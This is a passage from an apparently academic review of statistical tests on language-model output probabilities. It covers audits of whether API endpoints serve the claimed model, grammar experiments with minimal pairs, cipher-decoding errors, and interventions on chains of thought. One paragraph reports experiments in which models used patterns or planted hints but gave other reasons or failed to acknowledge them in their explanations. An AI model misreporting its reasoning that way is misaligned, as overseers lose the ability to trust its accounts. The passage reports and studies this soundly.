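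The same reasoning applies when a test finds no significant difference. With 400 samples per order and the usual 5 per cent threshold, this test would detect a true effect of 10 points about 88 per cent of the time, but one of 5 points only about 41 per cent of the time. A negative result would therefore be evidence against a 10-point effect, but only weak evidence against a 5-point one. Mayo and Spanos (2006) call reading too much into an insignificant difference the "fallacy of acceptance".

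The stopping rule matters because random differences come and go as data accumulate. A researcher who tests for a difference in either direction after every 80 samples per order, up to 400, and stops at the first result below the 5 per cent threshold would find a non-existent effect about 14 per cent of the time. Choosing among 20 unrelated questions is worse, because even with no true effect, at least one result falls below the threshold 64 per cent of the time.

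Some statisticians deny that the stopping rule affects the evidence. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who disagree with Mayo on this, use Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. That ratio is the same whatever rule the researcher used to decide when to stop collecting data. Mayo objects that the ratio can strongly favour a claim that has never been seriously tested. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so favours "90 per cent of swans are white" by an infinite factor, but it does almost nothing to rule out 30 per cent or 60 per cent. Experimenters on language models can mostly avoid this dispute, since samples are easy to generate and anyone who doubts a result can repeat the test with a fixed number of new ones.

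### When the probabilities are already known

A researcher with access to log-probabilities doesn't need the z-test for this question. She can compute the probability of "Rome" in each order with one pass through the network per order. If the values are 0.62 and 0.50, the difference is 0.12, apart from small rounding errors. Drawing 40,000 samples per order would raise z to about 34, but she would learn nothing new. Almost any two prompts give slightly different probabilities, so a null hypothesis of exact equality was almost certainly false before the test.

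What she doesn't know is whether the effect extends to other questions. To find out, she has to vary the prompts, and each prompt then counts as one observation. Suppose she computes the order effect for 36 questions and finds an average of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.12 from question to question. The standard error of the average is

$$\frac{0.12}{\sqrt{36}} = 0.02$$

so the average is three standard errors above zero. Each of the 36 differences is exact, and the uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of questions. She should choose them by a rule she can state, because 36 rewordings of the question about Rome would support a conclusion only about that question.

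### Do two endpoints serve the same model?

Some of the clearest tests of this kind concern endpoints, the addresses to which users send requests for a particular model. A provider may replace the model behind an endpoint without telling anyone. The null hypothesis, that two endpoints have the same output distribution for every prompt, is unusually precise.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether an endpoint has the same output distribution as a trusted copy of the model. It takes samples of text from both and scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which they match. If the distributions are equal, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test's median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4 per cent at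 a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The differences included watermarks and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).

In the summer of 2024, they then audited 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of the model, because the researchers counted serving either one as honest.

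### The permutation test in Log Probability Tracking

Log Probability Tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, compares log-probabilities instead of text. Serving noise makes them fluctuate, so a difference between two readings doesn't by itself show that the model has changed. The test has five steps.

1. The auditor sends the single letter "x" to each endpoint 10 times and asks for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens.
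2. Some tokens appear in only some of the 20 responses. Where one is missing, the auditor fills in the lowest log-probability in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
3. For each token $i$, the auditor averages the log-probabilities from each endpoint, which gives $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
4. The test statistic is the average gap between these means over all $n$ tokens:

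$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. The auditor pools the 20 responses, splits them at random into two groups of 10, and recomputes $S$. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share in which $S$ is at least as large as the original.

Suppose, for example, that two tokens have averages of −0.50 and −1.20 at one endpoint and −0.56 and −1.10 at the other. Then $S$ is (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.08, the p-value is 0.003. Shuffling works because, if the two endpoints are the same, it shouldn't matter which responses came from which. The test therefore requires no formula for the noise, but the noise must be similar at both endpoints. An auditor who queried one endpoint at a busy hour and the other at a quiet one could get a false alarm.

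The researchers tested the statistic on 290 versions of five open models, altered by methods such as further training, deleting weights or adding random noise. It separated altered from unaltered models with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with the statistic would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two tests.

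For live monitoring, the researchers replaced the p-value with a stricter rule, because hourly tests at a 5 per cent threshold would produce about 440 false alarms a year for every endpoint that never changed. They reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, 189 endpoints produced 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so the rate of false alarms in practice is unknown.

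### B3IT and nearly tied tokens

Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, B3IT, that needs only sampled text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts after which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely next token.

Suppose two tokens have equal logits and a small update raises one of them by 0.01. At temperature 1, their probabilities relative to each other move from 0.5 each to 0.5025 and 0.4975, a change that would take well over 100,000 samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, the same update moves them to 0.99995 and 0.00005. After an ordinary prompt where one token is clearly the most likely, the update would have no visible effect at a very low or zero temperature, because the model would choose the same token before and after.

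To find border inputs, the auditor sends many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that give more than one answer. Exact ties between the top tokens should be extremely rare, but rounding and serving noise make near-ties behave like exact ones. The researchers found at least one border input on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a reference and later draws three new samples to check for a change.

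The simplest rule reports a change if any token appears on one side only. For $k$ equally likely tokens, $n_1$ reference samples and $n_2$ new ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$k\left[\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + \left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_2}\right]$$

With two tokens, 50 reference samples and three new ones, the chance of a false alarm is 25 per cent, the same as the chance that three fair coin flips all land the same way. Applied separately to five independent prompts, the rule would give at least one false alarm 76 per cent of the time. It would almost never miss a change that left the model producing only one of the tokens, since that would require all 50 reference samples to have shown that token by chance.

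The researchers therefore measured the difference in token frequencies on each of five prompts, averaged the results, and set a threshold on the average. This gave an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Varying the prompts helped here too, since five prompts sampled 10 times each worked better than one prompt sampled 50 times. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different and larger one. This is better confirmation than the earlier monitoring study had, but it covers only one of the eight changes.

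### API-TAIL and honest variation

A dishonest provider might swap the model for only some requests. Honest providers use different temperatures, truncation rules, penalties for repeated words and system prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore uses a composite null hypothesis that the endpoint serves the claimed model under one of a range of legitimate settings.

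The auditor needs the claimed model's weights. She runs the model over each reply and finds how surprising each token is, as measured by its negative log-probability $s_t$. She then subtracts the average surprise $H_t$ that the model would expect at that position, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The expected surprise is 0.33, and the unlikely token's surprise is 2.30. If the reply is just the unlikely token, z is 3.

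A high temperature makes all the replies more surprising, while a substitute model makes only its own replies stand out. So the auditor first finds the temperature at which the z-scores of the whole batch add up to nearly zero, then counts the replies that still score above 3. The limit on that count comes from simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 settings, and is high enough to keep false alarms at or below about 5 per cent in each. In one set of tests with short replies, an endpoint failed if more than 7 of 200 replies scored above 3.

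The false alarm rate on 26 ordinary commercial endpoints never exceeded 6.9 per cent. To measure the test's power, the researchers mixed real replies from substitute models into batches from the claimed model. With 200 requests and 10 per cent substitution, the test detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform. On long replies, the test almost never detected that substitute, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

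| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Reported accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text from both sources | 250 per source | Median power 77.4% at 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Log Probability Tracking | Some log-probabilities | 10 per source | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| B3IT | Text at temperature 0 | 15, after 250 for reference | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
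| API-TAIL | Text, and the claimed model's weights | 200 | Power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings; false alarms at most 6.9% | Under $0.16 per audit, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics chip |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the tests. For example, API-TAIL checks for partial substitution, while B3IT checks for any change.

### What a rejection shows

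Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that two distributions differ in the respect the test measures, but not why they differ. Mayo (2024) makes the general point in *Response to Ben Recht's post* that a discrepancy from the null is not evidence for a theory just because the theory would explain it.

Log Probability Tracking can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer. API-TAIL flagged another endpoint in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones, but the provider documents that it adds its own system prompt. Some of the 11 Llama endpoints that failed in 2024 may likewise have had unusual settings rather than altered weights, because the null in that audit allowed for only two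 levels of precision.

Passing a test is informative only if the test had a good chance of catching a false claim. A pass on API-TAIL does little to rule out the substitute it almost never detects, and a check that uses only the letter "x" could miss a change that affects only rare prompts. The weight-based signatures described earlier are far more specific, but they need longer lists of log-probabilities or rankings than these endpoints return.

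### The Duhem problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. A prediction also depends on assumptions about the apparatus and the conditions, so when it fails, logic shows only that something in the whole set is wrong. If the hypothesis $H$ and the assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ together imply an outcome $O$, and $O$ doesn't occur, then

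$$\text{not } (H \text{ and } A_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } A_n)$$

In the doctor and patient example, the model gave "hurts" a probability of 0.09 when the claim predicted 0.04. A defender of the claim could reply that the words "written by a doctor" suggest a television doctor rather than the kind who might have written the open prompt, that the tokenizer might split "hurts" differently after a quotation mark, or that the server might add a hidden system prompt. Any of these explanations could be true, but a defender who has enough of them never has to give up the claim.

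Popper accepted that every test takes some background knowledge for granted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that repeated tests usually show which part is at fault, and he objected to changes made only to save a theory from the facts. An explanation for a failed prediction is legitimate if it leads to a new prediction. For example, if the prediction failed because of the label used to indicate the writer, then using a letterhead or a signature instead should produce the expected probabilities. If it doesn't, that explanation has failed too.

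Einstein's theory predicted twice as much bending of starlight as Newton's, and defenders of Newton proposed other causes for the extra bending measured during the eclipse. Mayo notes that many of these proposals fitted the data better than Einstein's prediction. Scientists tested each proposal separately and rejected it.

Experiments on language models have an advantage because researchers can often hold the suspected cause fixed or remove it. They can inspect the exact tokens that reach the network, run open weights on their own machine at 32-bit precision with no system prompt, and repeat the test with wordings chosen in advance. They can also check the test itself. Before comparing altered models with the originals, Chauvin and colleagues compared each original with itself 1,000 times, under simulated traffic from other users, to measure the difference that serving noise alone produced.

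Allowing for more innocent explanations can reduce false alarms, but it can also make a test less able to detect substitution. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27 per cent on short replies. They had independent grounds for including these penalties, because an earlier study had shown that the endpoint applied one. But each addition to the list can raise the threshold for detecting substitution. When they stopped fitting the temperature and instead set the threshold high enough to cover every permitted temperature, power against 10 per cent substitution fell to zero in three of the four main tests.

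## What have experiments on output probabilities shown about how models compute?

Most of the tests in the previous section compare one endpoint with another. Researchers can also study how a single model computes its probabilities by comparing the ones it gives to carefully chosen texts. Many mechanisms can produce the same distribution, so these experiments are most useful when two plausible mechanisms would produce different probabilities for the same text.

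### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". If a model regularly gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, it is sensitive to that feature. In an influential early study, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) compared the probabilities that LSTMs gave to singular and plural verbs after a given subject. LSTMs are an older type of neural network that reads a text one word at a time.

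Sentences are most informative when rival rules predict different verbs. A preference for "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" rules out the hypothesis that a model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, but a model that always used the first noun would also prefer "are". After "Behind the doors, the key to the cabinets", both rules predict "are", but the correct verb is "is", so a strong preference for "is" would rule out both. It wouldn't rule out a rule that picks the noun that doesn't follow a preposition, which is much simpler than a full grammatical analysis.

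Even if only one rule fit the results, a network could apply it in different ways. It might record that the subject is singular when it processes "key" and carry that information forward, or it might look back for the subject when it predicts the verb. Both methods could produce the same probabilities.

### Asking the model about grammar

Instead of comparing probabilities, a researcher can ask a model which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether the two methods agree. They used six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation, and gave them four tasks:

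- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better sentence of a minimal pair

For each task, the experiments first measured the probabilities the model gave to the words or sentences themselves. They then asked the model the question in three different ways and measured the probabilities of its possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No".

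Reading the model's probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as asking it questions. The two methods agreed less as the task and the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. In a small trial in Chinese, however, the direct method scored 0.6 on choosing the better sentence, while asking scored 0.8. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mainly on English may need some Chinese context before it can score a Chinese sentence well.

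Part of the gap comes from scoring. In the single-sentence task, the direct method still compared the two sentences in a pair, while a model answering questions had to judge each sentence correctly on its own. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for the grammatical sentence and 0.7 for the ungrammatical one. It answers "Yes" to both and scores 50 per cent, even though it gives "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence. The model that Villuri and colleagues tested on logic had the same problem when it answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. When Hu and Levy showed both sentences in one question, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance.

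They conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't show that a model lacks the grammatical regularity. Their results are also evidence against the simple hypothesis that one stored judgement determines both the sentence probabilities and the answers. A model might instead contain the information but fail to use it when answering, or it might misinterpret the question.

Hu and Levy suggest treating the sentence probabilities as a model's competence, or underlying knowledge, and its answers to questions as performance. Linguists make this distinction for people, who may know a rule and still slip when they are tired. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects it for language models, arguing that the network always computes its full distribution and gains nothing from extra time. That is true of a single pass through the network, but a model can improve by writing out intermediate steps. It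 is also easy to read too much into the word "competence", because the probability of a sentence and the probability of "Yes" after a question are both outputs of the same network in different contexts, and neither measures its hidden states.

### Can probability separate good sentences from bad ones?

The choice of method led to a dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada reported that three language models judged grammar inaccurately, changed their answers and were biased towards answering "yes". Jennifer Hu, Kyle Mahowald and others replied in 2024 that models agree with human judgements on key grammatical constructions. Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected that this reply held people and models to different standards, since people had judged sentences one at a time while the models were tested by comparing sentences. They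 also argued that if probability reflects grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no such threshold should exist. They treat the probability of a string $s$ as a sum over the messages $m$ that a writer might want to express, with $g = 1$ if the writer follows the grammar and $g = 0$ if the writer makes an error:

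$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g \in \{0,1\}} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

They assume that each message has one grammatical form and that errors are rare. For a minimal pair in which both the grammatical string $s$ and the ungrammatical string $s'$ convey the message $m^*$, this gives approximately

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m^*), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m^*) + \log \epsilon + \log A$$

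where $\epsilon$ is the small probability of an error and $A$ is a factor they treat as constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves only the cost of the error. Between sentences with different messages, nothing cancels.

Suppose that one message is a million times as common as another and that an error makes any sentence a thousand times less probable.

| Message | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
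|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Rare | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The grammatical sentence is more probable in each row, so every minimal-pair comparison is correct. But the ungrammatical sentence with the common message is more probable than the grammatical sentence with the rare one. If we pool the four sentences, probability separates the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones with an AUC of only 0.75. In a real case, GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

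Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese with four models. As predicted, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation generally weakened when the sentences differed more in meaning. The difference in log-probability also tended to be larger for pairs that people rated further apart. The researchers also predicted that agreement with human ratings would weaken as the pairs became less closely matched, but it didn't clearly do so in Chinese. The Chinese dataset had only 213 items, and the researchers suggest several possible causes, including the quality of the Chinese models.

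They also pooled the English sentences and tried five scores, including plain log-probability, log-probability averaged per token, and a score that corrects for rare words. None reached an AUC above 0.75, although the same models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80 per cent of minimal pairs.

This removes the main objection to minimal pairs. If the account is right, a model would separate unrelated sentences poorly whether or not it had learned the grammar, so poor separation isn't evidence either way. The evidence that models have learned the grammar is the 80 per cent accuracy on minimal pairs, which still leaves one pair in five wrong. The account also explains little about mechanism, because Hu and colleagues expect their predictions to hold for any model that has learned a reasonably accurate distribution over sentences, however the model computes it.

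Leivada and her co-authors are right that people can judge a sentence without seeing an alternative. Whether this makes comparing models with people unfair depends on whether both should take the same test or each should take one that suits it. But a controlled pair of sentences is enough to refute a proposed rule for how a model computes, even if people wouldn't need the second sentence to judge the first.

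### Predictions from the training objective

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that training rewards a model for predicting Internet text. They therefore expected a model's accuracy to depend on how probable the correct answer is as a piece of text, even on tasks where that probability should be irrelevant.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, turns "owl" into "bjy". Shifting the letters back decodes any message, whether or not it makes sense.

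Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a decoded message fits the cipher text, and the second measures how probable the message is as ordinary text. If the model decoded the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second wouldn't matter. Suppose the decoding is slightly uncertain, and "bjy" fits "owl" only 99 times better than it fits "own". After "Are they now building a bridge of their", "own" might be 1,000 times as probable as "owl". The odds then favour "own" by about ten to one, so the model writes the wrong word.

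"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks. Many of the tasks used 100 sentences from a news service, a second set with some words replaced by improbable ones of the same length, and a third set with the words also shuffled. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the high-probability sentences in rot-13, but only 13 per cent of the low-probability ones. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the answer was a high-probability sentence and 53 per cent if it was a low-probability one. Both models could spell almost all of 1,000 single-token words, so ignorance of spelling probably doesn't explain these differences. The sentence probabilities were estimated with GPT-2, so the results relate GPT-4's accuracy to another model's distribution.

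In their most demanding test, they predicted which wrong answers the models would give. They changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but unlikely word, such as "own" to "owl", and encoded the result. They expected the models to restore the original word when decoding, and both models did this more often than they decoded the sentence correctly. With a rarer cipher, GPT-4 sometimes produced text unrelated to the message. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be, that is the question", followed by more of Hamlet's speech. The Bayesian argument predicts this kind of mistake, because a model that has barely learned the cipher has to rely on what people usually write.

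The frequency of a task mattered too. GPT-4 sorted 80 per cent of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32 per cent into reverse alphabetical order, which a large collection of web text mentions about 150 times less often. To check whether sorting backwards is simply harder, the researchers also tested numbers, for which web text mentions descending order slightly more often than ascending order. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent for ascending and 80 per cent for descending order.

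These results rule out the hypothesis that the models decoded ciphers with an exact letter-by-letter procedure that worked equally well on every message. At least two other hypotheses remain possible. A model might shift each letter with some uncertainty and then replace unlikely results with more probable English. Or it might have memorised the encoded forms of many common words, and so do worse with rare ones. The pattern also isn't unique to systems trained on next-word prediction, since people reading bad handwriting are likely to replace an odd word with a plausible one for similar reasons.

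McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model calculates the two factors in the equation. They place their analysis at Marr's computational level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also places it there, and describes it as an example of predicting behaviour from the problem a system has to solve.

Some errors didn't fit the original prediction. When GPT-4 was asked to decode an encoded version of "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time", it wrote about a "decryption" and a "programming language". "Decryption" is much rarer than "decision", so its overall frequency can't explain the mistake. McCoy and colleagues attribute it to the instructions, which contained words such as "cipher" and "decode". That is plausible, but someone who can cite either overall frequency or the immediate context after seeing an error could explain many different errors.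 The errors that the researchers predicted are therefore better evidence.

### Do reasoning models still show the effect?

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. For example, it scored 99.9 per cent at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4.

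Tasks can still differ in difficulty when a model's scores are that close to 100 per cent. On the original sorting task, for example, o1 did about equally well at alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When the researchers made the task harder by using only words that began with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical order. They also looked at how many tokens o1 used in its hidden reasoning, or chain of thought, because OpenAI reported the number but not the text. The model tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was improbable. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for ordinary ones, although its accuracy was almost the same.

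McCoy and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model might make mistakes that favor more probable text while writing its chain of thought, as earlier models did when writing answers. Or it might consider several chains and prefer one that leads to a plausible-sounding answer. Accuracy and token counts can't distinguish between these explanations, and both could be true.

Some anecdotal evidence supports the second explanation. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, decoded a cipher correctly but repeatedly expressed doubt about its answer because it "does not make sense in English". It also failed to encode a text. A broader study from Google DeepMind, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), found that reasoning models failed at easy problems in counting, logic and planning, partly because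 they relied on statistical shortcuts. They failed even when they could solve problems with the same logic but different descriptions.

Neither study varied the probability of the correct answer as McCoy and colleagues did, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the cipher tests on a later reasoning model. If current models solve nearly all of these ciphers, researchers would have to use harder ones or compare token counts. They would also have to stop the models from running code, because otherwise the test could measure a letter-shifting program, which is equally accurate for any message.

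### Changing one step of written reasoning

Each token a reasoning model generates depends on the chain of thought before it, so researchers can change a sentence in the chain and measure how the distribution of final answers shifts. Although this changes only text, it intervenes on the model's computation.

Studying a model's output probabilities is a more reliable way to learn how it computes than asking it for its reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the examples in a prompt always listed the correct answer first. Models followed this pattern on new questions, but generally gave other reasons when asked to explain their choices. In another experiment, models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

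Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the final answer. They have the model finish the chain 100 times after a given sentence, then compare the answers with those it gives when that sentence is replaced by one with a different meaning. Suppose a model answers "12" in 80 of 100 runs after writing "I should check the units", and in 45 of 100 after the replacement. The shift is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points.

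A few sentences had an outsized influence, typically those in which the model made a plan or backtracked on an earlier step. Two other methods also found influential sentences. One identified sentences that receive unusually strong attention from all later ones, and the other blocked attention to a sentence and measured the effect on later tokens. Both require access to the network's internals, so their agreement with the text-only method is a useful check on it.

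Smaller effects are hard to detect with 100 runs. If the answers split about evenly, a difference must exceed 14 points to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Testing each of the 150 sentences in a long chain separately would also flag seven or eight by chance.

A large shift rules out the hypothesis that the model's answer was already fixed and the sentence had no effect on it. It doesn't show that the sentence matters because of its meaning. "Wait, let me check that" might help because a repeated calculation usually follows those words. The replacement may also have its own effect, especially if the model would rarely write it. Researchers can reduce this problem by sampling replacements from the model instead of writing them by hand.

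A small shift is harder to interpret. The sentence may be irrelevant, the model may restore the missing idea two sentences later, or it may have computed the answer in its hidden states before it wrote the sentence. One way to investigate the last possibility is to stop the chain early and ask for the answer. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version of this for multiple-choice questions. It gives the model longer and longer portions of a finished chain and records the probabilities of the answer letters at each stage. If one letter has nearly all the probability before the chain begins, the written steps are unlikely to have produced that answer. If the probabilities shift only after a particular step, the text up to that point probably contributed.

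A reasoning step can influence the answer without improving it. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how often models changed their approach partway through a problem. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 5 per cent of its reasoning chains, and GPT-4o in between 1.5 and 4.4 per cent, depending on the temperature. Answers that followed a change of approach were typically less accurate than the rest. The change may not cause the errors, because models may change approach mostly on problems that are hard for them. A researcher could test this by resampling from just before the change and comparing the runs that change approach with those that don't.

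### Can a model report its own distribution?

If a model could accurately describe its own probabilities, users who see only text could ask for them. But a correct report alone wouldn't show that the model had inspected those probabilities. For example, a model could use general knowledge of English to estimate how likely it is to choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet."

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states if they can know them in a way that others can't. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains, you can know you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while others have to infer it from your expression or what you tell them. The corresponding test for a language model is whether it predicts its own behaviour better than another model can from the same evidence.

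In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and report that some did so better than other models that had learned from the same behaviour. They conclude that a model can have access to facts about itself that its training data doesn't contain or imply. The result is evidence against the hypothesis that the self-predictions rested entirely on observable behaviour. But a model asked for the second letter of the answer it would give to some question could work out the answer and then report the letter. It would have an advantage over other models because it uses the same weights both times, and it wouldn't need to examine its own states in any richer sense.

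*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) used a stricter comparison on 21 open models that had no special training for the task. The study covered grammar and word prediction, where a model's reports can be checked against its probabilities. It tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model. If model A's answers have a correlation of 0.6 with both its own probabilities and those of a nearly identical model B, the answers contain information about English that both models share, but nothing specific to A.

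Song found no evidence of privileged access in either domain, even though both the answers and the probabilities gave high accuracy on the tasks. This fits what Hu and Levy found two years earlier. It means that, at least for these models, an ordinary answer about grammar can't be treated as a direct reading of the model's own distribution. The result doesn't settle whether models have such access to other facts about themselves, or could acquire it through training. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the evidence overall as mixed.

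Experiments have also tested whether models can infer the temperature used to generate their own text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a factual or crazy sentence about a subject such as elephants or unicorns. *In-Context Neurofeedback* reports that a model asked to infer the temperature from a sentence it wrote does no better than a different model given the same prompt and sentence. The network never receives the temperature as an input, so it has to infer it from the words. It might still have had an advantage, because it can compute exactly how improbable each word was under its own distribution, while another model can only approximate this. The results showed no sign that the models used this information.

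## How much do internal measurements add to output probabilities?

Several research groups have reported cases where a model answers a question wrongly even though its hidden states contain enough information to predict the right answer. How much the hidden states add depends on whether researchers compare them with the model's single answer, the probabilities of two tokens, or the whole next-token distribution. A probe of the hidden states that is much more accurate than the single answer may add little to the whole distribution.

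### A model that always answers YES

The most carefully controlled case is Qwen3-0.6B, the 0.6-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier that answered YES to 1,200 logical conclusions. Villuri and colleagues tested it on 600 logic problems, made from 30 patterns of deduction in 20 subject areas. For each problem, they asked whether the true conclusion followed from the premises, then asked the same about a false conclusion that differed by one edit. Most edits reversed the claim, but some only rearranged it, for example by swapping which of the module and the application built successfully and which passed its tests.

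The researchers trained a probe on hidden states from 29 of the 30 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every pattern. The probe's AUC of 0.964 therefore didn't depend on having seen the same pattern in training, but it could still have depended on how plausible each conclusion sounded by itself. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still reached 0.817, so much of the signal came from this plausibility. But for false conclusions that swapped the roles in a sentence while keeping its words, removing the premises cut the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so there the probe was mostly detecting something the model had computed from the premises.

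### A misplaced threshold

The model's logit margin between YES and NO, which needed no training, had an AUC of 0.887. But every margin was above zero, so the model gave YES a higher probability than NO each time. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

The researchers corrected this with one number, $\tau$, and counted the answer as YES only if the margin $m$ was above it:

$$m(x) > \tau$$

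They estimated $\tau$ from 29 patterns at a time and always got about 2.93. On the patterns they left out, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Another threshold could hardly have done better, because the average margins of valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart, and the best possible threshold for two normal distributions that far apart is right about 80 per cent of the time.

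Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as changing the threshold. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and accuracy rose to 82 per cent, but the AUC of the margin hardly changed (0.880 without the examples and 0.893 with them). The examples seem mainly to have removed a bias towards YES rather than improved the model's logic. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90 per cent, more than any threshold could achieve on the original margins.

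The model's answers carry no information about validity only if it always gives its most probable answer. The reported figures imply that the margins had an average of about 2.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.64. At temperature 1, the model would then answer NO about 9 per cent of the time to a conclusion one standard deviation below the average, and about 3 per cent of the time to a conclusion one standard deviation above it. A hundred samples of each would be barely enough to tell them apart. One answer per conclusion, many sampled answers and the log-probabilities are therefore different evidence about the same model. An evaluator who had only one answer per conclusion would wrongly infer that the model can't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

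The bias also depended on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The AUC of the margin varied much less. A threshold from one wording gave 77 to 83 per cent accuracy on wordings with a similar bias, but only 63 to 75 per cent where the bias differed by two standard deviations. Anyone using this correction would have to re-estimate it for each prompt.

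### Larger models

The probe's advantage over the margin was much smaller in two larger models from the same family.

| Measurement | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
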